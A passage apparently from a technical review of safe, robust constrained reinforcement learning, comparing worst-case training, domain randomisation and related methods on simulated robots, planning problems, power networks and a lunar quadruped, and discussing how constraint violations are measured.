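Training then adjusts the policy to increase V_r − λV_c, raising λ when the worst-case cost is above β and lowering it when the cost is below β. For a fixed policy and λ, repeating the two updates makes the predictions converge, because each repetition multiplies any error in them by at most γ.

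The agent acts only in the nominal simulator. At each step, two other simulators with altered physics start from the same state, apply the same action and return their own next states. These three simulators form the uncertainty set. In one task, the pole's mass is 0.1 in the nominal simulator and 0.2 and 0.5 in the others. Suppose the predicted future returns from the three next states are 60, 52 and 55, and the predicted future costs are 4, 5 and 9. The return update uses the lowest return, 52, and the cost update uses the highest cost, 9, even though they come from different simulators. The worst simulator can also change from one step to the next, as if the pole changed mass in mid-swing. Training therefore prepares the policy for conditions worse than those in any one of the simulators, which can make it overcautious.

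In another respect, the method may not be pessimistic enough. Over fifty steps, a heavy pole can carry the cart into situations that never arise with a light one, but the agent sees the heavy pole's motion only one step at a time.

### How far violations fell

Mankowitz and colleagues ran the main comparison on six tasks, with five random seeds each. They tested the policies on nine hold-out perturbations per task, or ten for the quadruped. They built every version on D4PG and all but one also on DMPO, both standard algorithms for robot control. The table gives averages over all hold-out settings.

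| Trained on | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal return and cost | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Worst-case return, nominal cost | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Nominal return, worst-case cost | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Worst-case return and cost | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |
| Average return, worst-case cost | 723 | 0.12 | – | – |

Training on the worst case for both return and cost cut overshoot by almost half. Nearly all of the reduction came from using the worst-case cost, since training on the worst-case return alone left overshoot almost unchanged. Return also rose, by 9% with D4PG and 26% with DMPO. The evidence for higher return is weaker than the evidence for lower overshoot, because the D4PG gain of 61 is smaller than the published spread of either of the two returns being compared (93 and 78).

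The remaining overshoot is large. The budgets were 0.115 for the three cartpole tasks, 0.1 for the two walker tasks and 0.7 for the quadruped. The paper defines overshoot using the average cost over an episode, which supports the looser reading of these budgets. If an unsafe step costs 1, the budgets allow 115, 100 and 700 unsafe steps per 1,000, and the robust policies exceeded them by an average of 100 steps. A cartpole policy with that overshoot would have almost twice its permitted cost, and an ordinary cartpole policy with an overshoot of 0.18 would have about 2.6 times.

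Individual tasks may differ considerably from the average, because it combines tasks with very different budgets. If each task counts equally, quadruped policies that were unsafe on every step would have an overshoot of 0.3, enough to account for half of the 0.10 average. Settings within budget count as zero, so the average overshoot among settings that exceeded their budgets was at least 0.10.

On the walker with altered thigh lengths, robust training had the opposite problem. With DMPO, both versions trained on worst-case cost met the budget in the nominal environment and a hold-out one, but with costs far below the limit. Mankowitz and colleagues accept that such policies may be overly conservative. The ordinary policy met its budget in the nominal environment without needing a penalty, so the multiplier λ soon fell to zero. After that, training only maximised return and did not discourage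 the policy from running close to the limit. The policy broke the constraint in the hold-out environment. In the robust versions, λ stayed above zero even though the measured cost was under budget, because it was adjusted using the estimated worst-case cost.

### A head start for the robust policies

The hold-out values in these tests were new to every policy, but the robust policies had trained on values much closer to them. For the cartpole's slider damping, the ordinary policy trained only with the nominal value of 0.001, while the robust policies also trained with 1.7 and 1.9. The hold-out values ran from 1.0 to 2.6. They were all at least 1,000 times the ordinary policy's training value, but the largest was only 1.37 times the robust policies' highest training value.

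Across the six tasks, 39 of the 55 hold-out values lie outside the range of the robust policies' training values, so most of the tests required some extrapolation. However, all but one lie on the same side of the nominal value as the altered simulators. Mankowitz and colleagues defend choosing the training and test values by hand on the grounds that practitioners often know a good deal about their systems. That is reasonable for a machine whose joints are known to stiffen with age, but the results are less informative about a machine that may change in a way its owner didn't foresee.

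### Robust training from one environment

Someone training on a real machine has a more basic problem, because they can't observe what would have happened with a heavier pole. To get around this, two methods from 2023 calculate altered next states from data collected in a single environment.

Risk-averse model uncertainty, Queeney and Benosman's method, makes random changes to each observed movement. Suppose the cart moves 10 cm in one step. The algorithm creates five versions of the movement, each between 8 and 12 cm, and treats every other coordinate of the state in the same way:

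altered next state = s + (s′ − s)(1 + x), with x drawn uniformly between −0.2 and 0.2

It predicts the future cost from each version, sorts the predictions from highest to lowest and takes a weighted average. With the published settings, the weights are about 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the predictions are 120, 110, 100, 90 and 80, the weighted average is about 109, compared with a plain average of 100. For return, the lowest predictions get the largest weights. Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to preparing for the worst of a set of probability distributions over altered environments, so the algorithm gets a form of worst-case protection without searching for the worst case.

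Optimal transport perturbations, from Queeney and colleagues, search for harmful changes to the next state. One small neural network learns to alter it so that the predicted return falls, and another learns to alter it so that the predicted cost rises. The experiments limited the typical size of these changes to 2% of the movement. A change of that size would turn a 10 cm movement into 9.8 or 10.2 cm. Optimal transport measures the distance between two probability distributions as the least effort needed to shift the probability of one into the shape of the other. The paper proves, under technical assumptions, that altering next states is equivalent to searching every transition model within a given distance of the nominal one.

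Both methods only calculate the altered states, so the robot never has to enter them. The experiments for both methods create these states by scaling the movement that actually happened, so a robot that is standing still remains still in every altered version. The training therefore does not include disturbances such as a gust of wind that starts the robot moving.

### Results against domain randomisation

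Domain randomisation is the usual way to prepare a policy for uncertain physics. It draws the simulator's settings at random during training and trains the policy to do well on average. Queeney and colleagues compared it with the two newer methods, using Queeney and Benosman's earlier design of five constrained tasks, a budget of 100 and five training runs for each method. The tests varied the cartpole's pole length from 0.75 to 1.25, the walker's torso length from 0.1 to 0.5, and the quadruped's torso density from 500 to 1,500, with the nominal value in the middle of each range.

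Domain randomisation had two versions. One trained on the middle half of the test range, such as pole lengths from 0.875 to 1.125. The other varied a property that the test did not, which was pole mass for the cartpole and friction for the other two bodies. The table also includes adversarial training, in which a second policy, trained to raise cost, controls the robot a certain percentage of the time.

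| Training method | Tests within budget | Return, relative to ordinary | Cost, relative to ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary constrained training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, tested property | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomisation, different property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Risk-averse model uncertainty | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Optimal transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
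| Adversarial training, 5% of the time | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial training, 10% of the time | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Domain randomisation earned the highest return when it varied the right property, but almost a quarter of its tests were still over budget. In the two running tasks, it did not reliably meet the constraint outside its training range. When it varied a different property, the share of tests over budget was 21 percentage points higher. This was hardly better than ordinary training overall, and on the cartpole it produced more violations than ordinary training did.

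Optimal transport perturbations stayed within budget more often than either version, without information about which property would change. The comparison depends on the test range, and a designer who knew that the pole would stay between 0.875 and 1.125 might still prefer domain randomisation for its higher return. Optimal transport perturbations also usually gave lower returns than ordinary training in the nominal environment. The 6% gain is an average over the test environments, including those where ordinary policies did badly.

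Adversarial training at 10% was about as safe as optimal transport perturbations, and the difference between 88% and 87% is not statistically significant. However, it was the only robust method in the table with a lower return than ordinary training. In the quadruped tasks it also had the highest cost during training, because the adversary caused actual unsafe steps in the training environment. Those unsafe steps would rule it out for many real machines. Optimal transport perturbations had the lowest total cost of all the methods during training.

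Most of these figures come from an algorithm that switches between raising reward and lowering cost, depending on whether the latest batch of data is within budget. Queeney and colleagues also ran ordinary training and optimal transport perturbations with a Lagrange multiplier, on the same five tasks and test environments. Ordinary training then stayed within budget in 62% of tests, and training with optimal transport perturbations did so in 92%, so the benefit doesn't depend on the switching algorithm. The Lagrangian versions were less safe during training. Ordinary Lagrangian policies met the nominal budget 85% of the time, compared with 97% for the switching algorithm. Queeney and colleagues suggest that this extra unsafe exploration may be why the Lagrangian policies did slightly better afterwards.

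Someone still has to decide how much disturbance to prepare for. Queeney and Benosman tried average changes of 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% on the two running tasks. Training with larger changes made the policies meet the constraint more reliably in the tests but lowered their return, so Queeney and Benosman chose 10% as a compromise for these simulated tasks. A real machine might need a larger or smaller figure, which its owner would have to estimate from measurements.

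### Why an average over environments falls short

Domain randomisation is weak partly because its constraint limits only the average cost over the training environments. Suppose a policy has a cost of 20 in half of them and 180 in the other half. Its average cost is 100, so it meets a budget of 100 even though it is far over budget in half of the environments. Adding more environments of the same two kinds would not help.

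The real machine may also differ from every simulator in the training set. As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, bound the effect on cost:

real cost ≤ average simulated cost + average of [γ L_C / (1 − γ)] × D

D is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of the next state. L_C is the most that the expected future cost can change when the state changes by one unit. The average in the last term is over the simulators and the states and actions that the policy encounters in them, so the possible error depends on what the policy does. It may be small for a robot walking slowly on level ground and large for the same robot jumping a ditch.

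Neither D nor L_C is known before the robot is in use. SPiDR, the method behind the SPiDR-PPO policies in RobustRLlib, uses disagreement between simulators as a stand-in. For each state and action, several simulators with different settings predict the next state. The method sums the variances of their predictions over all coordinates, multiplies the sum by a fixed weight, and adds the result to the cost. If three simulators predict that the robot's body will be at heights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 metres, the sample variance is 0.01, and with a weight of 20, height adds 0.2 to the step's cost. If all three predict 0.5, it adds nothing. For a four-legged robot, As and colleagues show that disagreement peaks when the robot stumbles or flips over.

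They prove that a policy meets its budget on the real machine if the added cost is large enough to cover the true gap. They report that the method met its constraints on two real robotic platforms without training on them, and that it performed as well as or better than ordinary domain randomisation. Tests on real machines are stronger evidence than a change of pole length in a simulator, because nobody chose the difference between training and test.

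The guarantee depends on how well disagreement among the simulators reflects their error. If every simulator leaves out the same thing, such as a loose joint, they will all make the same wrong prediction and the added cost will be zero. According to As and colleagues, disagreement works best when the real environment is close to the simulated ones. It can also make the robot too cautious, keeping it out of places that are rewarding and safe but hard to simulate.

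### Errors in what the robot observes

A sensor error can cause violations even when the physics is unchanged. Suppose a walker has a limit of 1.0 on the speed of its joints and has learned to move them at 0.98. If its sensors start to read 0.05 too low, it will speed up until the reading is 0.98 again, which puts the true speed at 1.03. The walker then exceeds the limit at every step while its readings stay below it. Constrained training makes this failure more likely because the fastest permitted policy runs just under the limit.

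Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) write in *TCRL* that earlier work, including a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues on disturbed observations, showed that constrained policies are highly vulnerable to deliberate disturbance. *TCRL* studies disturbance that is correlated over time.

Their method, TCRL, trains a network to predict the cost of the worst action the policy might take if its readings were wrong by a limited amount, and constrains that cost. It also places two limits on the sequence of rewards, meant to make the rewards harder for an attacker to predict. The researchers tested it on two tasks from the Bullet-Safety-Gym benchmark, in which a ball runs or moves in circles. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes and ten random seeds, under the worst time-correlated disturbance the researchers could train.

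| Training method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, no disturbance | 631 | 75.4 |
| The same, with random disturbance | 600 | 72.8 |
| The same, with an adversary | 522 | 25.3 |
| TCRL | 709 | 3.8 |

Random disturbance in training lowered the cost by only about 3%. Random errors rarely push in the most harmful direction for many steps in a row, so training on them does little to prepare a policy for a disturbance that does. Training with an adversary lowered the cost by two-thirds, but the result varied widely (mean 25.3, standard deviation 27.7). TCRL's cost was 95% lower than with ordinary training. Its reward was also higher, but every reward figure has a standard deviation of at least 170, so the difference is weak evidence of an improvement.

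The paper is a three-page extended abstract and does not give the cost budget, so readers can't tell from the table how often each policy met it. The paper also doesn't separate the effect of the cost predictions from that of the limits on reward. The cost predictions are clearly connected to safety, but limits on reward would help only against a disturbance that exploits patterns in the reward, which a sensor that has drifted out of calibration doesn't do. One of the published formulas trains the cost network on the lowest predicted cost, where the rest of the method calls for the highest. This is probably a misprint, but anyone reproducing the method would need to check it.

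### Learning safely in a new environment

The methods above freeze the policy after training, but sometimes a robot has to keep learning in its new environment, where its mistakes may do harm. In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) address this with two policies, a guide and a student.

The guide trains in a controlled environment, such as a simulator, before anyone has specified the task. It has a cost to avoid but no task reward, so the easiest safe behaviour is to stand still. The researchers therefore give it a bonus for covering distance. They also disturb its actions during training, either with random noise or with an adversary that tries to raise the cost. As an alternative, they reward the guide for varying its actions. In preliminary tests, disturbing actions had worked better than disturbing observations or applying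 physical forces.

The student then learns the task in the new environment. It controls the robot until the first unsafe step of an episode, then the guide takes over. The student also gets a reward for imitating the guide, weighted by the Lagrange multiplier, so it imitates more closely when its cost has been too high. The handover can't prevent the unsafe step that triggers it, so the method suits a budget of 25 unsafe steps better than a requirement of none.

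Guides trained with disturbed actions tended to have lower costs in the worst environments, without losing performance overall. In difficult environments, some of them allowed the student to learn with no violations, which guides trained without disturbance did not achieve. However, a very cautious guide is not necessarily the best teacher. A guide that stands still may be safe everywhere, but the student learns nothing from it and may then cause more violations while exploring on its own.

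Zubia and colleagues also prove a condition for safe transfer. Suppose the guide's budget is no larger than the new environment's, and the guide stays within its budget under all dynamics up to a distance δ from those of its training environment. If this range covers every version of the new environment that might occur, the guide also stays within budget there. Most of the difficulty is in making δ large enough. Training with more disturbance increases δ, but the size of the increase can be derived from theory only in special cases, so the researchers choose the amount of disturbance by experiment. When the new environment is very different from the training environment, there may be no policy that stays within budget over the whole range.

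### Would a smaller nominal budget do as well?

All of these methods add something to training, such as extra simulators, an adversary or more neural networks. A much simpler approach could be to train in the nominal environment with a smaller budget than the real one, and rely on the difference to cover any increase in cost. If the real limit is 100 unsafe steps, the training budget might be 70.

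Choosing the 70 is difficult. In the invented cartpole results, a policy with a cost of 92 at the nominal pole length had a cost of 130 at a length of 1.7 and 180 at 0.5. If a change in length multiplies the cost by a fixed factor, the factor at 0.5 is 180/92 = 1.96, and the nominal cost has to be at most 100/1.96 = 51 to stay within 100 at that length. If the change instead adds a fixed amount, that amount is 180 - 92 = 88, and the nominal cost has to be at most 12.

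| Pole length | Cost of the tested policy | Nominal cost needed, if cost is multiplied | Nominal cost needed, if cost is added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 130 | 71 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 180 | 51 | 12 |
| 0.3 | 310 | 30 | Impossible |

To find out which assumption is closer to the truth, the designer would have to train policies at two or more budgets, test them all on the altered poles and measure how much the perturbed cost falls as the nominal cost falls. The perturbed cost may not fall at all if the easiest way to cut nominal cost has no effect on what goes wrong with a short pole.

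The bound from As and colleagues gives a margin without this experiment, but it can be very large. Suppose there is one simulator, γ is 0.99, and the simulated and real positions of the robot differ by 1 mm after each step. Suppose also that moving the robot by 10 cm changes its expected discounted cost by at most 1, so L_C is 10 per metre. The margin is then

0.99 × 10 × 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.99

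A steady rate of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 corresponds to a discounted budget of about 2.5. Subtracting the margin leaves about 1.5, or 15 unsafe steps per 1,000. With an error of 3 mm per step, the margin is almost 3, which is more than the entire budget, so no positive training budget can guarantee safety under this bound. The bound allows for the worst case, and the true increase in cost may be far smaller.

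A more serious objection is that the cost often includes only violations, not near misses. Suppose a cart has to stay within 1.0 metre of the centre of its track. One policy swings it out to 0.99 metres and another to 0.80. Both have a nominal cost of zero, so both meet any budget, however small. If a change in the physics lengthens every swing by 5%, the first policy takes the cart to 1.04 metres and breaks the limit on each swing, while the second takes it only to 0.84.

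In such cases, the designer should tighten the limit inside the cost function and leave the number of permitted violations unchanged. To allow for swings 5% longer, the training limit would be 1.0/1.05, or about 0.95 metres. In the Real-World RL Suite, this means using a lower safety coefficient in training than in testing. The designer still has to know enough about the change to guess how much longer the swings will be. Worst-case training has an advantage here because it can keep the cart well away from the limit when a disturbance would matter and let it come closer otherwise.

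Mankowitz and colleagues did not include a policy with a tightened nominal budget among their baselines, and neither did the papers on risk-averse model uncertainty and optimal transport perturbations. On the walker with altered thighs, the robust policies had nominal costs far below the limit, while the ordinary policy's multiplier had fallen to zero. Some of the difference between them on the hold-out perturbation may therefore have come from the lower nominal cost alone. Training the ordinary algorithm with the robust policy's nominal cost as its budget would separate this effect from that of robust training. If both policies then did equally well on altered thighs, the extra simulators would have been unnecessary for that task.

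Queeney and Benosman came close to testing the other kind of margin. Before their main experiments, they trained ordinary constrained policies with safety coefficients of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30, and chose for each task the strictest one that caused little or no loss of return. For the walking quadruped this was 0.15, so a designer whose real limit corresponded to 0.30 could have trained at 0.15 with no loss of return in the nominal environment. For the cartpole it was 0.30, implying that a stricter limit would have reduced the return. The policies trained at lower coefficients could have been tested against the looser limit in altered environments, but the paper reports only their rewards during training.

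## Realistic control tasks

Most of the policies described so far control simulated robots with fairly simple limits, such as staying out of a marked zone or keeping a cart near the middle of its track. A constrained policy for a drone or a power network has to work with limits in newtons, metres per second or volts. Motors have a maximum force, commands take effect late, and several limits usually apply at once. Eventually the policy also has to work on a real machine.

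These tasks also differ from point-robot navigation in that doing nothing can be unsafe. In Safety Gym, a robot can usually keep its cost low by standing still, although it then fails to do its task. A drone that stops its rotors falls, and a grid operator who does nothing may leave customers without power. A policy for such a system needs some skill just to stay within its limits, so poor training leads to violations as well as lost reward.

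### Drones and cartpoles with known physics

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a set of simulated tasks for comparing reinforcement learning directly with the methods that control engineers already use. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review from the same group, describes the aim as tasks simple enough for many researchers to adopt, yet realistic enough to represent useful robots. The suite has a cartpole, a drone that moves only up and down, and a drone that moves in a vertical plane. Each has to hold a position or follow a path, such as a circle.

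The tester writes each constraint as a function of the state x and the command u, which must not exceed zero at any step i:

c_j(x_i, u_i) ≤ 0 for every i

To keep a drone above 0.9 metres, the constraint function is 0.9 minus its height. For a motor that can deliver at most 5 newtons, the function is the commanded thrust minus 5. Both limits can apply at once, and they must hold at every step, so there is no budget of permitted violations to set.

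The tester can also randomise the starting state, the masses and the pole length. Other options are to push the robot with an outside force such as wind, or to add errors to its commands and readings. An error can be continuous noise, a lasting offset or a single jolt.

Even a modest error can use up a margin quickly. The vertical drone accelerates at T/m − g, where T is thrust, m is mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose it starts at rest at 1 metre with the thrust needed to hover at its expected mass, but its true mass is 10% higher. It then accelerates downwards at 9.81 × (1 − 1/1.1) = 0.89 m/s². Unless the controller corrects the thrust, the drone falls below the 0.9-metre limit in just under half a second.

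Unlike Safety Gym and the Real-World RL Suite, safe-control-gym can give the controller the equations of motion. A classical method called LQR uses a linear approximation of these equations to calculate each command. Model predictive control finds the sequence of commands with the best predicted result over a short period ahead, carries out the first command, then repeats. GP-MPC adds a statistical model that learns how the true motion differs from the equations. When that model is uncertain, GP-MPC stays further from the limits. PPO and SAC receive no equations and learn by trial and error.

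Yuan and colleagues gave GP-MPC a model that overestimated the physical parameters by 150%. On the cartpole, it still followed nearly the same path as LQR with the correct parameters. Before any learning, it did as well as PPO and SAC did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience, and it reached its best performance with at most about a tenth of their data.

GP-MPC also needed much less data to reduce constraint violations than PPO with a safety layer, a learned filter that corrects unsafe commands. After training, the two satisfied the constraints about equally well, while plain PPO still violated them more often. Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's lower data needs largely to its prior model. Two equations describe a cartpole's physics, but nobody has such a compact model of a legged robot on loose soil, so GP-MPC's advantage may be smaller there.

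In one test, the drone's permitted region was narrower than the path it had to follow, so it could not follow the path exactly and stay inside the region. GP-MPC met the constraints but followed the path less accurately. PPO with a safety layer did not balance accuracy and constraints well.

The robustness tests changed the pole's length or added noise to the cartpole's commands. Training with random pole lengths made PPO less sensitive to the length. RAP, which trains against adversaries that disturb its commands, coped well with noisy commands but less well with a different pole length. LQR and GP-MPC seemed less affected by pole length than the learned policies. Their results under noise are less clear, because the paper describes both as no less resilient than PPO or RAP but also explains why noise degraded GP-MPC. None of the learned policies had trained with a cost budget, so the tests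 can't show whether a policy trained with one would have stayed within it.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that safe-control-gym may suit research on moving policies from simulation to real robots better than Safety Gym does, because it can imitate more of a real robot's imperfections. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis built on safe-control-gym, measures safety by transfer, constraint satisfaction and robustness. But Yuan and colleagues ran their own comparisons entirely in simulation, so their results do not show that a controller that does well in the suite will do well on a real drone.

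### Nine planning problems and one budget

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) applies constrained reinforcement learning to operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, instead of robotics. It trains eight standard safe algorithms on each of nine problems, with a cost budget of 25 throughout. The table covers the basic version of each problem, with costs averaged over ten test episodes.

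| Problem | What adds to the cost | Algorithms within budget | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory across a supply chain | Orders, stock or backlogs outside their limits | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Batteries and generators on a grid | Commands or states out of range, power imbalance | 6 of 8 | 0.02 |
| Switching power stations on and off | Switching too soon, changing output too fast | 5 of 8 | 0 |
| Expanding a power system | Too many generators in a region, unmet demand | 4 of 8 | 0 |
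| Compressor maintenance | Maintenance too early, too late or interrupted, demand not matched | 1 of 8 | 19.9 |
| Chemical batches | Stock outside its limits, unavailable equipment, infeasible batch sizes | 0 of 8 | 71 |
| Chemical batches assigned to machines | As above, with limits for each machine | 0 of 8 | 71 |
| Blending liquids | Stock outside its limits, filling and emptying a blender at once, poor-quality blends | 0 of 8 | 180 |
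| Air-separation plant | Overfull tanks, missed deliveries | 0 of 8 | 11,748 |

The costs in different rows are not comparable. In the air-separation plant, the cost is the amount of excess or missing product multiplied by a penalty weight, so doubling the weight would double the cost. In the chemical problems, the cost combines a count of violations with a measure of how far the simulator had to correct the policy's commands. If the policy sets a batch size of 80 but there is only enough material for 50, the simulator makes 50 and adds a cost for the difference of 30. A high cost there may mean that the policy relies on these corrections, not that the plant would be damaged. A budget of 25 therefore does not mean the same thing across the nine problems, even though these tasks resemble industrial ones more closely than Safety Gym does.

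The main comparison covers seven of these problems plus a version of the maintenance problem with random machine failures. TRPOLag, which combines a Lagrange multiplier with small policy updates, did best, staying within budget in five of the eight cases. Three algorithms that learn from stored past data stayed within budget in only four of their 24 cases, and three of those four were on the inventory problem, where every algorithm had zero cost.

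The failures are informative because good solutions exist. Ramanujam and colleagues used Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, to find the best solution that satisfied every constraint. A tester therefore knows that the budget can be met, which can be unclear with a very short pole. But Gurobi, unlike the learning algorithms, works from a full mathematical description of each problem.

Ramanujam and colleagues blame the structure of the problems. A small change in a command can suddenly make a schedule infeasible, and a mistake may not cause a violation until several periods later. These reasons are plausible, but longer training might also have reduced the costs on the two chemical problems. Those runs took only 7 to 22 minutes, and Ramanujam and colleagues describe the learning as slow.

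Combining several constraints into one cost also caused problems. In the blending problem, three algorithms eliminated stock violations but increasingly broke the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time. In the air-separation plant, policies that had learned to avoid overfilling the tanks began to miss deliveries. The total cost does not show these trade-offs, so the tester has to record violations of each constraint separately.

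A policy can have zero safety cost and still perform poorly. In the inventory problem, the best learned policy earned 7,599, about a third less than the optimum of 11,266. A simple rule that orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level earned 10,949, although the paper does not report the rule's safety cost. Results were better for switching power stations, where FOCOPS, another algorithm that limits the size of policy updates, had zero safety cost and operating expenses about 12% above the optimum.

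These tests mostly repeat the training conditions. The algorithms also trained with random machine failures, so the version with those failures is not a perturbation test either. Yet on the maintenance problem, the test costs of P3O, which uses an adaptive penalty, and FOCOPS differed from their training costs by more than 100 and by more than 30%. Training cost can therefore be a poor predictor of test cost even when the environment has not changed.

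### Power networks

*PowerZooJax* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents five constrained tasks in running an electricity system, and its evaluation includes stress conditions not used in training. In one task, four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads share a local network with 141 connection points. Each device has its own agent, which observes nearby voltages and its device's state. The agents share a reward for reducing energy losses, with separate costs for voltage violations, overloaded lines and infeasible device commands.

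Another task is to run a data centre with solar panels, a battery, a diesel generator and a connection to the main grid. A single agent schedules computing jobs, cooling and power every five minutes for a day. Power imbalance, overheated servers and unfinished work each have a separate cost. During an outage, the site can disconnect from the grid and run on its own power. The agent then has less power to divide between cooling and computing, so reducing one cost can raise another.

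A rule change could cause violations as easily as an outage can. If a regulator narrowed the permitted voltage range after training, agents that had learned to run close to the old limits would violate the new ones, even though the physics was the same. The battery, solar and load agents might also be unable to observe this change directly, because the published list of their observations includes voltages but not voltage limits.

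### A four-legged robot in lunar gravity

In *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) set more of their limits in physical units. They trained a simulated Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot with an arm on its back, to walk to a target and move the end of its arm to a given position and angle. One policy controls all 18 joints, 50 times a second. In training, commands arrived up to 40 milliseconds late, readings contained noise, and friction and body mass varied.

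The training method does not use a cost budget. At each step, it reduces the current reward and all later rewards by a fraction δ, which depends on the worst violation at that step:

δ = max over i of p_i × min(1, excess_i / largest excess_i)

The term excess_i is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, and the denominator is a running estimate of the largest excess seen in training. The weight p_i rises to 0.25 for soft constraints and is 1 for hard ones, such as falling over. Suppose the robot walks at 0.35 m/s against a soft limit of 0.25, and the largest excess so far is 0.40. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.10/0.40, or about 6%. After ten such steps (a fifth of a second), later rewards count for about half as much.

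This method can encourage violations if the reward includes penalties. Suppose a step earns 0.2 for the task and loses 0.6 for using too much power, for a total of −0.4. A violation with δ = 0.25 raises that total to −0.3, so breaking the limit improves the return. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues avoid this by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high power use, which keeps every reward at or above zero.

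The policy was tested in 5,000 ten-second episodes on easy, rough ground. Three other policies were also trained, one with only the hard constraints and two that each lacked one soft constraint. The table gives the percentage of time each policy violated each soft constraint.

| Quantity and limit | All constraints | Hard constraints only | No body-speed limit | No joint-deviation limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
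| Hip and thigh torque, 23.5 N·m | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Knee torque, 35 N·m | 0.006 | 13.92 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Leg joint speed, 30 rad/s | 0 | 4.89 | 0 | 0 |
| Body speed, 0.25 m/s | 11.58 | 22.66 | 21.79 | 12.78 |
| Joint deviation from normal stance, 0.4 rad | 6.45 | 38.60 | 7.94 | 52.91 |
| Stumbling (sideways force on a foot over 4 times the vertical force) | 0 | 3.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed of a slipping foot, 0.2 m/s | 2.52 | 4.27 | 2.53 | 2.75 |

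When training left out the joint-deviation limit, the robot's legs were outside that limit 52.91% of the time, compared with 6.45% with it. The reward and the other soft limits did little to keep the legs near their normal stance. The remaining limits may therefore not make up for one that a designer leaves out.

The 52.91% is also higher than the 38.60% for the policy without any soft constraints. The robot may have bent its legs further to comply with the other limits, but each column has only one trained policy, so the difference could also be due to chance.

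The full policy broke the speed limit 11.58% of the time, partly because the farthest targets are hard to reach in time without speeding. They are 2.5 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side, or about 2.7 metres away. The reward encourages the robot to bring its body within 0.3 metres of the target, which takes about 9.6 seconds of a 10-second episode at the speed limit. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues regard these violations as an intended result of using a soft limit. However, the robot also gets more reward for reaching nearby targets sooner, which encourages speeding even when there is plenty of time. Repeating the test with longer episodes would help separate the two causes.

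The designers never set a limit on the share of time the policy may spend in violation, so there is no way to tell whether 11.58% is within budget. Under Safety Gym's allowance of 2.5%, the policy would exceed the limit on body speed and joint deviation, and narrowly exceed it on slipping.

On hills, the share of time in violation rose with difficulty:

| Quantity | Easy hills | Average hills | Hard hills |
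|---|---|---|---|
| Body speed | 11.66% | 13.79% | 15.14% |
| Joint deviation | 5.22% | 5.95% | 8.16% |
| Slipping foot | 2.55% | 2.89% | 3.50% |
| Knee torque | 0.003% | 0.007% | 0.022% |

Violations of the other soft limits stayed at or below 0.005%. These increases are modest, but training had already included hills of increasing difficulty. Only the soft ground was new, since the robot had trained on rigid surfaces. The study does not report violations on rigid ground, so the effect of softness on safety is unknown.

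The study reports only how accurately the arm reached its target in craters and on soils of different densities. The average position error was 3.22 cm in easy conditions and about 13 cm in the steepest craters, which had 30-degree slopes. Loose soil added about 2 cm of error on difficult hills. A robot could keep its arm accurate by walking faster or bending its legs further, so these figures do not show whether it stayed within its limits.

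The full policy broke no hard constraint in the 5,000 episodes on easy ground. It never fell over, touched the ground with anything but its feet, or put a foot down with more than 150 newtons of force. But the test covered only about 14 hours of simulated operation, so it can't rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate of one hard-constraint violation every five hours. That rate would be far too high on the Moon, where nobody could help the robot if it fell.

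### From simulation to hardware

None of the results in this section comes from hardware. Pan and colleagues use demand records from real networks, but they simulate the networks. The evidence from real machines comes from SPiDR, discussed earlier, which met its constraints on two robotic platforms without training on them.

These tasks at least make it possible to test whether a policy transfers to a real robot. Safety Gym's simplest robot, Point, is an abstraction, so a good result with it is weak evidence of how any particular machine would perform. Researchers could run the lunar policy on a Go2, which is widely available. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues propose doing so with equipment that supports part of the robot's weight to imitate lunar gravity.

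A hardware test would include effects missing from the simulator. The lunar simulator models soft ground as a damped spring, which lets the feet sink but doesn't reproduce how soil grains move under a sustained load. It also gives the policy a map of the surrounding terrain with random noise, whereas on the Moon, dust and long shadows could hide the same hole from a real depth sensor for many steps in a row. The simulated landscapes come from a computer procedure, not from measurements of the Moon.

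The cost itself is harder to measure on a real robot than in simulation. A simulator provides the exact sideways speed of each foot and the force on it, so the tester can count every slip. On hardware, the tester must add sensors or estimate these quantities from the robot's own readings. An error in the robot's estimate of its foot motion can both cause a slip and keep it out of the recorded cost. A hardware test of a safety budget therefore needs measurements that are independent of the sensors the policy uses.

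## How constraint violations are measured and reported

A simulator, or independent sensors on a real machine, can provide a reliable record of every unsafe step. A tester still has to reduce that record to a few numbers, and the choice of numbers can determine which of two policies looks safer.

### Two policies with the same average

Suppose policies A and B each have a budget of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. A tester runs both policies on five floors with different friction, using enough episodes on each floor to measure the mean number of unsafe steps per episode accurately.

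| | Floor 1 | Floor 2 | Floor 3 | Floor 4 | Floor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
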